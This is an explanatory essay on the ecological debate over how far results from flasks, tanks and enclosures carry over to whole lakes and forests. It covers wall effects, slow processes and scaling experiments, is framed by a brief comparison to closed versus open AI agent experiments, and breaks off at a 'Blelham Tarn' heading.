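# Microcosm versus whole-ecosystem experiments in ecology, and what they imply for AI agent experiments

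## What the dispute is about

Ecologists study how organisms interact with one another and with the water, soil and air around them. Their experiments range in size from a flask of pond water to an entire lake or forested valley. The small experiments are cheap and easy to repeat, but a flask lacks the fish and bottom mud of a lake. Ecologists have long argued about when a result from a small container also holds for a lake or a forest.

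The lake ecologist Schindler (1998) argued in *Whole-Ecosystem Experiments* that small experiments often give "highly replicable, but spurious, answers" unless their designers mimic the main processes of an ecosystem, and that managers need evidence from whole ecosystems to decide with confidence. Drenner and Mazumder (1999) disputed *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology* in a comment with the same title. They argued that little information supports the claim that small laboratory systems are distinct from natural lakes.

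Experimenters with AI agents (language models that use tools over many steps to pursue a goal) face a similar choice. They can run the agents either in a closed software world, where they can set every rule and repeat every run, or on an open platform, where the agents encounter people, software and other agents that the experimenters did not supply.

### The sizes of experiment

A microcosm is a small contained ecological system, usually a bottle, flask or dish in a laboratory. Some microcosms occur naturally, such as the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants, each of which holds a small food web of insect larvae, protozoa and bacteria. Srivastava, Kolasa and colleagues recommended these leaves in *Are natural microcosms useful model systems for ecology?* A mesocosm is a larger container, such as an outdoor tank or an artificial pond, that holds part of a natural community. An enclosure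 is a kind of mesocosm that researchers make by walling off part of a real lake or bay with a plastic bag or curtain.

A whole-ecosystem experiment is a deliberate change to an entire lake, watershed or other natural system. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues add, in *Evaluating Alternative Explanations in Ecosystem Experiments*, that the system must be large enough to contain the physical, chemical and biological context of the process under study. This requirement concerns what the system contains, so its volume matters only indirectly. A pond might be large enough for a study of algae but too small for a study of ducks that feed on several ponds.

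A watershed is the area of land that drains to one stream or lake. It is a convenient unit for forest experiments because, if little water escapes underground, most of what rain washes out of the soil leaves by a single stream, where researchers can measure it.

Ecologists have never agreed on the boundaries between these sizes. Stewart, Dossena and colleagues (2013), in *Mesocosm Experiments as a Tool for Ecological Climate-Change Research*, call their own limits arbitrary. Macaulay, Jeppesen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing grand ecological challenges in aquatic ecosystems*, decline to specify how realistic a mesocosm must be. They define it as a system that reproduces a representative natural community or ecosystem, which includes some systems that other ecologists call microcosms. The most useful figures on what researchers do in practice are the medians that Petersen, Kemp and colleagues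 (2003) give for published studies in aquatic mesocosms.

| Kind of experiment | Volume | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic microcosm | generally under 1 litre | no figure | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Experiment at the smallest scale | may be under 1 litre | under a week | Stewart and colleagues |
| Aquatic mesocosm | generally 1 to 100 litres | no figure | Srivastava and colleagues |
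| Mesocosm | 1 to several thousand litres | between a week and decades | Stewart and colleagues |
| Aquatic mesocosm, median of published studies | 1,700 litres | 49 days | Petersen and colleagues |
| Experiment at the largest scale | about 1 million litres | several decades | Stewart and colleagues |

Even the last row is small compared with a real lake. Peter Lake in Michigan, where ecologists have run whole-lake experiments for decades, is a fairly small lake, with an area of 2.7 hectares and a mean depth of 5.7 metres. But it holds about 154 million litres, roughly 90,000 times the volume of the median mesocosm.

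Comparing experiments by litres and days can mislead, though, because what counts as a long experiment depends on the organism. Srivastava and colleagues point out that most microscopic organisms go through many generations in a few weeks in a small container. An experiment on larger animals can run for several years and still record only their initial, temporary response.

A reference ecosystem is a similar, untreated ecosystem that researchers measure alongside the treated one. If a warm summer turns both lakes green, the comparison keeps researchers from attributing the change to their treatment. Replication means applying the same treatment independently to several experimental units, so that researchers can see how much the units differ by chance. Researchers routinely replicate treatments in flasks but rarely do so in lakes. Carpenter and colleagues explain that a system may be unique,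 a second one may cost too much, or repeating the manipulation may raise ethical objections.

### Control, realism and generality

Petersen and colleagues describe the choice of an experiment's size as a balance among three properties. Control is the ability to relate cause to effect, and to replicate and repeat the experiment. Realism is the degree to which the results mimic nature. Generality is the range of systems to which the results apply.

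Suppose a researcher wants to know whether phosphorus makes a lake greener. She fills twenty flasks from one bucket of lake water and adds phosphorus to ten of them. If those ten turn greener than the rest, phosphorus is almost certainly the reason, since the flasks differ in little else. But the flasks leave out the lake's fish and mud, either of which might cancel or enlarge the effect. If she adds phosphorus to a whole lake instead, she includes both, but she has only one treated lake, one run of weather and, at best, one reference lake nearby, so she can be less sure that phosphorus caused any change.

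Carpenter and colleagues explain that statistical reasons favour small, brief experiments, which are easy to replicate, while ecological reasons favour large, long ones, because larger and slower processes constrain the one under study. In their example, a study of how nutrients limit a grassland's growth may have to consider the slow development of the soil and the long-distance migrations of large grazing mammals. They report that researchers who experiment on ecosystems usually prioritise the right scale over replication.

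Neither microcosm nor whole-ecosystem experiments automatically produce general results. Bulling (2006), in *Using model systems to address the biodiversity ecosystem functioning process*, observes that tight control ties a result to the particular organisms and set-up that produced it. A whole-lake experiment is realistic, but its result comes from only one lake. Schindler, who had doubts about small experiments, also found that results from small lakes need a correction for scale before anyone applies them to large ones. Petersen and colleagues similarly complain that the lakes and plots used in field research tend to be orders of magnitude smaller and shallower than the systems researchers draw conclusions about.

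Petersen and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a small system may behave differently from a large one. Some effects of scale are fundamental, meaning they occur in nature as well as in tanks. For example, a shallow lake differs from a deep lake much as a shallow tank differs from a deep tank. Researchers who understand such an effect may be able to correct for it when applying tank results to a lake. Other effects are artifacts of enclosure, such as the growth of organisms on the tank's walls. These have no counterpart in the lake, so researchers have to remove them or at least know how large they are.

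How closely a container must match a lake also depends on how the result will be used. Srivastava and colleagues list several uses of a model system. An ecologist may use it as a direct stand-in, as when a tank serves to predict the effects of a pollutant, and then the tank must respond as the lake would. She may use it to screen hypotheses, in which case rough agreement is enough to show which effects deserve an expensive test in a lake. Or she may use it to test and develop a theory, knowing that the theory will need new numbers elsewhere. They summarize the laboratory flask as a way to find out whether an effect *can* occur. Whether it *does* occur in nature, and matters there, is a separate question. Much of the dispute concerns experiments that showed only that an effect can occur, but that people took as evidence that it occurs and matters in nature.

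### How a lake works

A result from a container should hold in a lake when the processes that determine the outcome in the lake also operate in the container and have had time to act. Judging this requires knowing what those processes are.

Most of the algae that matter here are microscopic and drift in open water. They capture light with the green pigment chlorophyll, so ecologists estimate how much algae the water holds from its chlorophyll concentration. This method is approximate, because the amount of chlorophyll in a cell varies with the light, but it is quick and almost universally used.

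Besides light, algae need carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, and their growth slows when any one of these runs short. When people add nutrients to a lake through sewage or farm runoff, algae can multiply into thick blooms, a change known as eutrophication. Observation alone could not show which nutrient was responsible. Stewart and colleagues note that nitrogen and phosphorus levels rise and fall together so closely in nature that ecologists needed experiments to separate their effects.

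A lake gets these nutrients from different sources. Carbon dioxide passes between the air and the water. Nitrogen gas also dissolves from the air, and although most algae cannot use it, some cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria that ecologists usually count among the algae) can convert it into a usable form. Phosphorus has no comparable supply in the air, so most of it comes from the surrounding land, inflowing streams and the lake's own sediment. A sealed bottle shuts out all these sources, so an experiment in one can give the wrong answer about which nutrient causes eutrophication. Van Bastelaere (2020), in a student poster on the scale of lake experiments, recounts how bottle experiments led researchers to blame carbon, because the bottles excluded the exchange with the atmosphere that supplies a whole lake with enough carbon.

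Depth matters because deeper lakes form layers in summer. In a temperate lake of reasonable depth, the sun warms the surface water, which becomes lighter and floats on the colder water beneath. Wind stirs the warm layer but rarely reaches the cold one. Algae grow in the sunlit upper layer, and when they die, many sink and carry their nutrients down. The deep layer has no contact with the air until autumn, when the surface cools and the whole lake can mix again. Meanwhile, bacteria decomposing the dead algae may use up the oxygen near the bottom, and sediment without oxygen often releases phosphorus it had held. A bag of surface water has no deep layer or sediment, so an experiment in one can follow only the upper part of this cycle.

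Ecologists calculate a lake's water renewal time, the time it takes to replace its water, by dividing its volume by its yearly outflow. A lake of one million cubic metres that loses 200,000 cubic metres a year has a renewal time of five years. If the supply of a dissolved nutrient to this lake suddenly doubles and stays there, the nutrient's concentration rises gradually to a new steady value. In a well-mixed lake where the nutrient leaves only by the outflow, the concentration after a time *t* has moved a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*) of the way to that value, where *T* is the renewal time. After 49 days, the length of the median mesocosm study, that fraction is under 3 percent. After five years it is 63 percent. In real lakes, phosphorus also sinks into the sediment, which shortens the wait, and can come back out, which lengthens the lake's recovery once people cut the supply. Ecologists call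 changes like this, which take much longer than a typical small experiment, slow processes. An experimenter can skip the wait by adding the full dose to a tank on the first day, but she then has to assume the final concentration, which she might have wanted to find out.

The food chain also affects how much algae a lake has. In many lakes, large fish such as bass eat small fish such as minnows, the small fish eat zooplankton (tiny drifting animals), and the zooplankton graze on algae. A change at the top can pass down to the bottom, which ecologists call a trophic cascade. More bass, for example, should mean fewer minnows, and so more zooplankton and less algae. Two lakes with the same phosphorus can therefore differ in greenness because they have different fish. Carpenter and colleagues judged that they had to study this in whole lakes, since the mechanisms depend on fish that move around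 the entire lake and on the structure of the water from top to bottom.

### A short chronology

According to Stewart and colleagues, ecologists have used some form of mesocosm since at least the early twentieth century. The US Forest Service set up the Hubbard Brook Experimental Forest in New Hampshire in 1955, and researchers began studying its watersheds as ecosystems in 1963. The Experimental Lakes Area in northwestern Ontario opened in 1968, and its first whole-lake experiment, on Lake 227, began a year later. In the 1980s ecologists argued about the statistics of experiments with a single treated system. The published dispute over microcosms began in 1996 with a paper by Stephen Carpenter, himself a whole-lake experimenter, and ran until 1999. Ecologists continued to use small containers afterward. *Microcosm experiments can inform global ecological problems* (2007) argued for them again,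 and in 2025 Macaulay and colleagues were still looking for ways around the limits of mesocosms in space and time.

The two famous outdoor programmes, on lakes and forests, were already about thirty years old in the 1990s, so they could not have resulted from ecologists losing faith in microcosms that decade. Each programme also began with a practical problem of its own.

The Forest Service founded Hubbard Brook out of concern that logging increased flooding and erosion, according to *Watershed studies at the Hubbard Brook Experimental Forest*, and first used its small watersheds to monitor streamflow and weather before experimental harvests. Later, in the early 1960s, Herbert Bormann and others proposed using the same watersheds to follow chemical elements through a forest, according to the LTER Network, the American network of long-term ecological research sites. Bormann started the ecosystem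 study with Gene Likens, Noye Johnson and Robert Pierce.

The Canadian programme grew out of alarm about algal blooms in the Great Lakes, especially Lake Erie. Schindler's timeline in *ELA- Ancient History and Early Experiments* begins with a 1965 report on Great Lakes pollution by the International Joint Commission, a body of the American and Canadian governments. A new federal laboratory in Winnipeg took up the problem the next year, and its staff surveyed 463 lakes on the ground and by helicopter to find a site, according to IISD, the institute that now runs the Experimental Lakes Area. The method had precedents in Wisconsin, where Waldo Johnson, one of the programme's founders, had done research on Peter Lake and neighbouring Paul Lake as a student. The Center for Limnology's *Canada Closing World-Renowned Experimental Lakes Area* (2012) traces the Canadian concept partly to him. The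 whole-lake results that Schindler compared with those from bottles and mesocosms in 1998 came from this programme.

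## Laboratory microcosms and the charge of limited relevance

Ecologists did much of their work in flasks to test theory, not to predict what a lake would do. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote equations for how competing species, and predators and prey, change each other's numbers. The equations gave definite predictions, but these were hard to check outdoors, where weather, migration and dozens of other species also affect the counts. A flask that holds only two species is much closer to the situation the equations describe.

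### Three tests of theory

The competition equations concern two populations that draw on the same resources. Solé, Maull and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Ecosystems*, give a version in which the first population grows at the rate

*μN*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *βN*₂) / *C*)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, *μ* is the first population's growth rate when uncrowded, and *C* is the number of individuals the container can support. The coefficient *β* measures how much each competitor slows the first species' growth, relative to one more member of that species. If *β* is 0.5, two competitors slow growth as much as one extra member. A matching equation, with its own *β*, describes the second species. When both coefficients are below 1, the species coexist. When only one is above 1, the species whose equation contains it dies out. When both are above 1, either species can win,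 depending on their starting numbers.

Georgy Gause tested these ideas in Moscow and published the results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew two single-celled protists, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in small tubes, fed them a fixed ration of bacteria every day, and counted the cells in samples. When grown alone, each species multiplied and then levelled off. When he put them together, both grew at first, but *P. aurelia* then displaced *P. caudatum*. The tubes met the equations' assumptions of a steady supply of one food, no predators, and nowhere else for the losing species to live.

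The equations predict repeating cycles for predators and prey. Prey multiply while predators are scarce, the predators then multiply and eat most of the prey, the predators starve, and the prey recover. Gause tried to produce these cycles with *P. caudatum* and *Didinium nasutum*, a protist that eats it. In clear liquid, the *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. When he left sediment in the tube, some prey survived there until the predators had starved, and then multiplied alone. He got cycles only by adding one fresh individual of each species every third day. The equations treat a population as a continuous quantity that can shrink to a thousandth of an animal and grow back, but the *Paramecium* in a tube can't recover once the last one has been eaten.

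In *Experimental Studies on Predation* (1958), Carl Huffaker asked whether predator and prey could persist without restocking if their habitat were more complex. The prey was a mite that feeds on oranges, and the predator was another mite that eats the first. He covered most of each orange to limit the food, and mixed oranges with rubber balls to vary the distance between feeding places. In simple arrangements, the predators found nearly all the prey and then starved. His most elaborate array had 252 oranges, with barriers of petroleum jelly that slowed the crawling predators and small wooden posts from which the prey could drift away on silk threads. Prey could now reach an empty orange and breed before the predators arrived. Both populations rose and fell three times before the predators died out.

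Another theoretical question is why food chains have so few links. Each level passes on only part of the energy it takes in, so one hypothesis is that unproductive habitats cannot support a top predator. Christina Kaunzinger and Peter Morin tested this in *Productivity Controls Food-Chain Properties in Microbial Communities* (1998). They compared bacteria alone, bacteria with a protist that eats them, and a three-level chain with *Didinium* at the top, and varied productivity by changing the nutrient concentration. The three-level chain persisted only when productivity was high enough. The effect of extra nutrients on each level also depended on the length of the chain, as simple models had predicted. In those models, extra nutrients increase the number of bacteria when they live alone, but when a grazer is present, the grazer increases instead. The same test with moose and wolves would take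 decades, and nobody could repeat it at several levels of productivity while holding everything else constant.

These experiments show that competition can eliminate a species, that space can prolong a predator's coexistence with its prey, and that productivity can limit a food chain. The results also depend on the set-up. In Gause's experiments, *Didinium* exterminated *Paramecium* only without sediment, which ponds have in abundance, so the same outcome can't be assumed in ponds.

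### The exchange in *Ecology*

In a 1996 special feature of the journal *Ecology*, Stephen Carpenter argued that the small size and short duration of microcosms exclude or distort features that matter in communities and ecosystems, such as wide-ranging fish and slow processes. He also thought that microcosms could divert research and the training of students. Without field studies at an appropriate scale to give them context, he wrote, they become "irrelevant and diversionary". *Experimental Venue and Estimation of Interaction Strength* (Chalcraft, Binckley and Resetarits, 2005) quotes that phrase but omits the condition, under which flask experiments can still be relevant if they accompany work in lakes.

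The worry about diversion is understandable, because a student can complete several flask experiments in the time a lake takes to respond to one treatment, so a field that rewards publications will tend to produce more flask experiments. In the same special feature, Ives, Foufopoulos and colleagues (1996), in *Bottle or Big‐Scale Studies*, surveyed journals and textbooks on interactions between species. They asked how common microcosm experiments were, whether they differed from other studies in duration or number of species, and how often other researchers and textbooks cited them. Such counts can measure the influence of microcosms, but harm is harder to show. Carpenter would also need evidence that ecologists drew wrong conclusions from microcosms or neglected better studies.

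Drenner and Mazumder replied in 1999 with a different view of what microcosms contribute to research and graduate education in aquatic ecology. They also objected to Carpenter's evidence and, according to Chalcraft and colleagues, showed that his comparison was confounded, meaning that some other factor varied along with the one under study. For example, if an experimenter compares flasks in summer with lakes in spring, the season may explain any difference she finds.

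Chalcraft and colleagues, who use outdoor tanks in their own research, describe how this can happen. David Skelly had compared tadpoles in cattle tanks with tadpoles in screened enclosures inside natural ponds. Crowding affected competition between two frog species in the tanks but had no detectable effect in the enclosures, and he concluded that the enclosures were more realistic. However, his tanks held well water, forest leaves and rabbit chow, while the enclosures held pond water and pond litter. The tanks also got more light, and he filled them after the ponds had filled. Skelly could have matched all of these conditions. Because he did not, his study could not isolate the effect of the container.

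If Drenner and Mazumder were right about the confounding, Carpenter's comparison was poor evidence that microcosm results are misleading. That wouldn't show that the results are a good guide to what happens in lakes. To test that, researchers would have to apply the same treatment to microcosms and lakes and compare the results, as Schindler did with nutrients.

Carpenter's reply appeared in 1999 alongside the comment, and Michael Huston added a synthesis. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Huston suggested using some systems for quick tests of conceptual models and others for checking those models against nature. Most ecologists could probably accept this division of labour in principle, but they would still have to decide how much of each kind of work to do, and Carpenter's complaint was largely about that balance.

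### The defence of microcosms as tests of theory

Defenders of microcosms often start from the point that a flask isn't meant to resemble a lake. In *Ecological Experiments with Model Systems* (1995), John Lawton described such experiments as "halfway houses" between theory and real ecosystems. Jessup and colleagues argued in *Big Questions, Small Worlds* (2004) that laboratory systems, like mathematical models, are useful because they simplify nature. A microcosm that reproduced every detail of a lake would be as hard to understand as the lake itself.

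This defence is strongest when an experiment contradicts a theory. Suppose that, according to a theory, predator and prey populations must cycle under certain conditions, but when an experimenter creates those conditions in a tube, the prey die out. The theory is then incomplete, whatever happens in lakes. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say that a general theory which fails in any common type of ecosystem is, by definition, not general. An experiment that agrees with the theory shows only that the predicted effect can occur.

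*Microcosm experiments can inform global ecological problems* goes further, arguing that small experiments, together with theory, can speed up practical solutions to problems such as the design of nature reserves and the response of ecosystems to climate change. That is a reasonable hope, since nobody can run a replicated experiment on the whole planet. But a reserve manager needs to know what will happen in her reserve, so she needs a way to apply results from a container to that particular place.

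Drake and Kramer (2011), in *Mechanistic Analogy*, try to say when this is legitimate. They point out that every experiment is unrealistic in some respect, so rejecting microcosms for lack of realism alone would also mean rejecting much of the rest of experimental ecology. In their account, a microcosm is a sound model when its "essential properties" are analogous to those of nature. This seems right, but it leaves open which properties are essential. Carpenter considered the movement of fish around a lake to be one of them, and more experiments in flasks without fish cannot prove him wrong.

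### From "can happen" to "does happen here"

To show that competition of the kind Gause observed keeps a protist out of a particular pond, an ecologist would need to find out whether the protist and its competitor eat the same food there and whether that food is scarce enough to limit them. In terms of the equations, she would need to know that *β* is above 1 for the missing species in the pond itself, since a value measured in a tube depends on the food and temperature there.

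She would also have to consider what the tube leaves out. Srivastava and colleagues describe an experiment in pitcher plants that tested a theory about dispersal, the movement of organisms between communities. The theory predicts that communities have the most species at intermediate dispersal, because the best competitors exclude the others when dispersal is low, and species that disperse poorly cannot persist in the region when it is high. The experimenters transferred measured volumes of water between pitchers and found the predicted pattern, but it disappeared when predators were present. An experiment without predators would have shown correctly that the mechanism can work, but it would have misled anyone trying to predict the diversity of pitchers that contain predators.

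A flask can produce the same outcome as nature through a different mechanism, so a match between the two does not settle the question either. Solé and colleagues describe two engineered bacterial strains that behave like predator and prey, although neither eats the other. The "prey" release a signal that causes the "predators" to make an antidote to their own toxin, so the predators survive when prey are common. The predators release a signal that makes the prey produce a toxin and die. The two populations rise and fall in turn, much as in the classical predator-prey equations. An ecologist who saw only the counts could easily conclude that one strain was eating the other. To tell the difference, she would have to examine the cells or intervene in a way that affects only one of the two mechanisms.

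Even good evidence from one natural site may not apply to another. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment on water fleas in coastal rock pools in which local extinctions became more frequent as the number of species in a pool rose, as some theories assume. In desert rock pools, however, researchers could explain the number of species by colonization from the surroundings and the drying of the pools, without any extinctions from competition. *Ecological Complexity* calls this variation in ecosystems' behaviour across space or time causal heterogeneity, and argues that it causes many of the difficulties ecologists have with generalization and prediction.

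The most direct evidence would come from removing the competitor from part of the pond, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the missing species can now establish itself. The ecologist can still use the flask results to decide which species to remove and roughly how long to wait.

### Natural microcosms as a middle way

Srivastava and colleagues proposed doing more experiments in small natural habitats, such as pitcher plants and rock pools. They explain that results from beakers may not apply to nature, partly because the species in a beaker often have no history together and do not occur in natural proportions. *Functional biology in its natural context* stresses that organisms evolve within networks of interactions, and that those networks evolve with them. Pitcher plants and rock pools keep much of this history and are small enough for an experimenter to apply treatments to dozens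 of them.

Researchers cut moss into fragments and followed the mites and other tiny arthropods living in it. Rare species disappeared first, which hardly changed the total mass of animals. Mass fell more when common species declined, before they too went extinct. Counting extinctions at any given moment would therefore have given a poor estimate of the damage. Corridors of moss between the fragments reduced both the extinctions and the loss of mass. An equivalent experiment on mammals in a forest would take far longer, and deliberately causing mammal extinctions would be much harder to defend.

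These habitats are open to their surroundings. The food web in a pitcher lives on drowned insects from outside. *Aquatic islands in the sky* describes a similar exchange in water-filled tree holes, which receive leaf litter from the forest and send back adult insects. This openness makes them more realistic than a closed flask, but an experimenter's treatment wears off as new organisms arrive. The right scale also differs between species in the same pitcher. A rotifer, a microscopic animal, spends its whole life in one pitcher, while a mosquito spends only its larval stage there before flying off across the bog. A drying pitcher can therefore stand in for the loss of a whole local population of rotifers, but for mosquitoes it shows only how larval survival varies from place to place.

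One objection is that such habitats are too peculiar to represent larger ones. A drought can wipe out the animals in a tree hole and barely affect the surrounding forest, and a rock pool warms and cools more in a day than a large lake does. Srivastava and colleagues answer that disturbance and extinction are probably important in all communities and are easier to see in small ones. They add that the difference might mostly disappear if ecologists measured time in generations. A drought every summer is rare for an animal that breeds every week, while severe fires many years apart may be only a few generations apart for a tree that lives for two centuries. But they acknowledge that ecologists had rarely studied how such effects scale with generation time, so in 2004 their answer was mostly a proposal for research.

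In a later review, *Natural microcosms in ecology*, Srivastava, Trzcinski and colleagues examined 824 studies of six natural microcosms and judged that 314 (38 percent) used the habitat as a model system to test theory. Most of the studies concerned processes within a single local community and within one generation. Long-term processes and the effects of invasive species were particularly under-represented. The shortage of long-term studies is a little disappointing, because most of the organisms in these habitats breed quickly.

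### Whether laboratory communities reproduce natural patterns

The flask experiments by Gause and by Kaunzinger and Morin used two or three kinds of organism. Solé and colleagues note that such small sets of interactions cannot capture the patterns that emerge in whole communities. Microbiologists can now start instead with the hundreds of kinds of bacteria in a pinch of soil, grow many copies of the community, and identify its members by sequencing their DNA.

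Shoemaker, Sánchez and Grilli (2025), in *Macroecological patterns in experimental microbial communities*, used data from an experiment of this type to test whether laboratory communities show the same statistical patterns as natural ones. The experimenters had started about 100 communities from a single soil sample and fed them only glucose. They moved 1/125 of each culture into fresh medium every 48 hours, 18 times in all. A population must double about seven times to recover from such a dilution, so the experiment covered roughly 125 doublings in 36 days. In some treatments they also added migrants for the first 12 transfers, either from the original soil community or from a mixture of all the current cultures.

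Researchers had already found three patterns in microbial communities from many natural environments. The abundance of each kind of bacterium varies between communities according to a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. Kinds with a higher average abundance also have a higher variance, which is known as Taylor's law. The average abundances across kinds follow a lognormal distribution, with many rare kinds and a few very common ones. Shoemaker and colleagues found all three patterns in the laboratory cultures, despite the constant conditions and single food.

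They explain the patterns with a model called the stochastic logistic model, in which each population grows towards a ceiling while random changes in the environment speed up or slow down its growth. If *σ* is the strength of these random changes, the model gives

variance / mean² = *σ* / (2 − *σ*)

When *σ* is the same for every kind of bacterium, the right-hand side is constant, so doubling the average abundance quadruples the variance, which is one form of Taylor's law. Migration altered the observed patterns. After Shoemaker and colleagues added migration, dilution and sampling to the model, its predictions were consistent with the outcomes.

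The experiment also helped distinguish between rival mechanisms. A different model, in which the randomness comes from individual births, deaths and arrivals, predicts the same gamma distribution, so ecologists could not tell the two models apart by surveying that pattern in nature. But without migration, the rival model predicts that any kind of bacterium still present should increase without limit, and the cultures without migrants did not behave that way. Ecologists can prevent migration in the laboratory by not adding migrants, but they cannot prevent it in a natural soil.

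This is good evidence that laboratory communities are not statistical oddities, but weaker evidence that they resemble any particular soil, because the three patterns also occur across very different natural environments. The basic model also has no term for one kind of bacterium eating, poisoning or competing with another. If it can produce the patterns without such interactions, a match between flask and field is little evidence that the interactions are the same in both. To learn how a new predator would affect a soil community, a researcher would still have to add one and measure the effect.

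## Tanks and enclosures, and what their walls change

Most fish need more room than a flask has, so ecologists who want fish in a replicated experiment usually use outdoor tanks or lake enclosures. The walls give algae a place to grow, shade the water, shelter it from the wind, and keep out streams and wandering animals.

### How much wall a container has

Algae grow on almost any lit surface under water, including the walls of a tank, where they take up nutrients that would otherwise feed the drifting algae. An experimenter who adds phosphorus and measures chlorophyll in the open water may therefore see only a small response, even though algae on the walls took up much of the phosphorus.

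A cylinder of diameter *d* and depth *z* has a wall area of π*dz* and a volume of π*d*²*z*/4. The wall area per unit volume is therefore 4/*d*, which depends only on the width, so making a tank deeper doesn't reduce it. The table applies this to a bucket, an outdoor tank, five tanks from a research programme in Maryland, a very large enclosure in the English lake Blelham Tarn, and an imaginary round lake. The sizes of the Maryland tanks follow from the volumes and proportions that Petersen and colleagues give.

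| Container | Diameter | Wall area per cubic metre of water |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 0.15 m | 27 m² |
| Maryland tank, 0.1 m³, 1 m deep | 0.36 m | 11 m² |
| Maryland tank, 0.1 m³, 0.46 m deep | 0.52 m | 7.6 m² |
| Maryland tank, 1 m³, 1 m deep | 1.13 m | 3.5 m² |
| Outdoor tank | 2.24 m | 1.8 m² |
| Maryland tank, 10 m³, 2.15 m deep | 2.43 m | 1.6 m² |
| Maryland tank, 10 m³, 1 m deep | 3.57 m | 1.1 m² |
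| Blelham Tarn enclosure | 46 m | 0.09 m² |
| Round lake | 500 m | 0.008 m² |

The bucket has about fifteen times as much wall per litre as the outdoor tank, which has more than 200 times as much as the lake.

The formula leaves out the bottom, which adds 1/*z* square metres of surface per cubic metre of water, or 2.2 in a tank filled to 45 centimetres. This is less of a problem if the tank represents a pond, because ponds also have a large bottom area for their volume, and Macaulay and colleagues point out that bottom-dwelling organisms are a natural part of such systems. Wall growth is the biggest problem when a tank represents the open water of a deep lake or the sea.

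The wall effect also gets worse with time. In *Experiments with Lake Phytoplankton in Large Enclosures*, Lund recounts that samples of around 100 millilitres were unsatisfactory for studying drifting algae, so larger and larger containers were tried. These worked for short experiments. But a lake's algae go through a sequence of changes over months, and in experiments that long, attached algae became more and more abundant relative to drifting ones. Stopping early avoids much of the wall effect but misses the slow processes.

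### Varying the size on purpose

Experimenters could scrub the walls, but when Petersen and colleagues reviewed published mesocosm studies, they found that few did. They also found that researchers tend to keep the same proportions when they build a bigger tank, making it both wider and deeper. The bigger tank then has less wall, sediment and water surface per litre. If it behaves differently from a small tank, nobody can tell which of these changes is responsible.

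The Maryland programme, the Multiscale Experimental Ecosystem Research Center, separated them by building fifteen tanks, three of each of five designs. Three designs had the same depth, three had the same proportions, and two pairs had the same volume but different shapes. The researchers put in water and ten centimetres of mixed sediment from Chesapeake Bay, lit the tanks for twelve hours a day, stirred them to imitate the tide, and replaced a tenth of the water daily.

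They first tested two rules about depth. Light arrives per square metre of surface, so when light limits the algae, photosynthesis beneath each square metre should be the same in every tank. Per cubic metre it should then be

*P* = *C*₁ / *z*

where *C*₁ is a constant, so a tank twice as deep has half the photosynthesis per litre. Nutrients are different, because algae encounter them per cubic metre of water. When nutrients limit growth, photosynthesis per cubic metre should be constant, and photosynthesis per square metre should rise in proportion to depth. In experiments of four to six weeks, the tanks followed both rules. When the researchers added a pulse of nutrients to the nutrient-poor tanks, these moved temporarily towards the light-limited pattern, as one would expect.

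The researchers then checked whether the tanks predicted Chesapeake Bay itself. They fitted the 1/*z* rule to the tanks alone and again to the tanks and field data together. For photosynthesis, the constant was almost the same in both fits, and the same was true for the mass of zooplankton. The recycling of nitrogen from the sediment also followed a 1/*z* curve closely in the tanks, but that curve predicted the bay badly, and nobody could have seen this from the tank data alone. The researchers had disturbed the sediment just before each experiment, which may have released extra nitrogen, and their stirring was much less realistic at the bottom than in the open water.

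Algae on the walls accounted for a smaller share of photosynthesis in wider tanks. The share would have fallen in proportion to 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius, if algae had grown equally fast on every wall, but growth per square metre of wall also changed with the tank's width. Petersen and colleagues suggest that algae on the walls of wide tanks may have had better access to light or nutrients. The 4/*d* calculation therefore gives the amount of wall but only a rough idea of its effect. Petersen and colleagues used a computer model fitted to the tanks and concluded that the effect would be acceptably small if the walls were cleaned twice a week and the radius was at least two metres. None of the programme's own fifteen tanks was that wide, and a tank of that radius and one metre deep holds over seven times as much as the median mesocosm.

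### Animals, water and time

The researchers also stocked tanks with bay anchovies, small schooling fish that eat zooplankton, and weighed them at the start and end. Over 30 days, the anchovies grew faster in tanks with more water per area of wall, probably because fish that keep meeting walls feed less efficiently. They grew as fast as wild anchovies only in the ten-cubic-metre tanks. In a 74-day experiment, they grew much more slowly in tanks of every size, and the researchers suspected that the fish had eaten the zooplankton faster than it could recover.

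Petersen and colleagues concluded that fish behaved realistically in their tanks only when the tanks held at least ten cubic metres and the experiment lasted 30 days or less. The time limit is less certain than the size limit, because the longer experiment also had twice as many fish per cubic metre, and realistic behaviour might have lasted longer with fewer fish. Still, by these limits the median mesocosm study is too small and runs too long.

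Anchovies in the bay also feed in schools that pass through a patch of water, eat heavily and leave. To imitate this, the researchers periodically put fourteen fish per cubic metre into some tanks and then netted them out. They kept four per cubic metre in other tanks all the time, matching the total fish-hours. Copepods, a common kind of zooplankton, were scarcer in the tanks with constant fish, apparently because those in the other tanks could recover between visits. An experimenter who stocks a tank at a lake's average fish density can therefore overestimate the effect of the fish.

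Researchers usually have to leave larger animals out of mesocosms. Stewart and colleagues note that vertebrates are often missing, except perhaps small fish and amphibians. *Ponds as experimental arenas for studying animal movement* proposes small ponds as a compromise, because researchers can control and tag every fish, and the fish still have room for their main kinds of behaviour.

Most mesocosms also exchange no water with their surroundings, so they cannot reproduce the effects of water flowing in and out. In the one-cubic-metre Maryland tanks, replacing more of the water each day increased the algae. It reduced zooplankton when the incoming water was rich in nutrients, because the flow washed them out, but increased them when the water was poor in nutrients, because the flow brought nutrients for the algae they ate.

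Short experiments can also measure a system while it is still recovering from being set up. The Maryland researchers kept six artificial salt marshes for five years. For the first two years, the plants grew considerably faster than is typical in natural marshes, probably because the disturbed sediment was full of nutrients and there was plenty of bare, sunlit ground. Growth then fell to natural levels. Most marsh experiments in tanks last days to weeks, so they may measure how a treatment affects a newly planted marsh, which could differ from its effect on an established one. Carpenter's criticism of the short duration of microcosms applies to these tanks too.

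### Blelham Tarn

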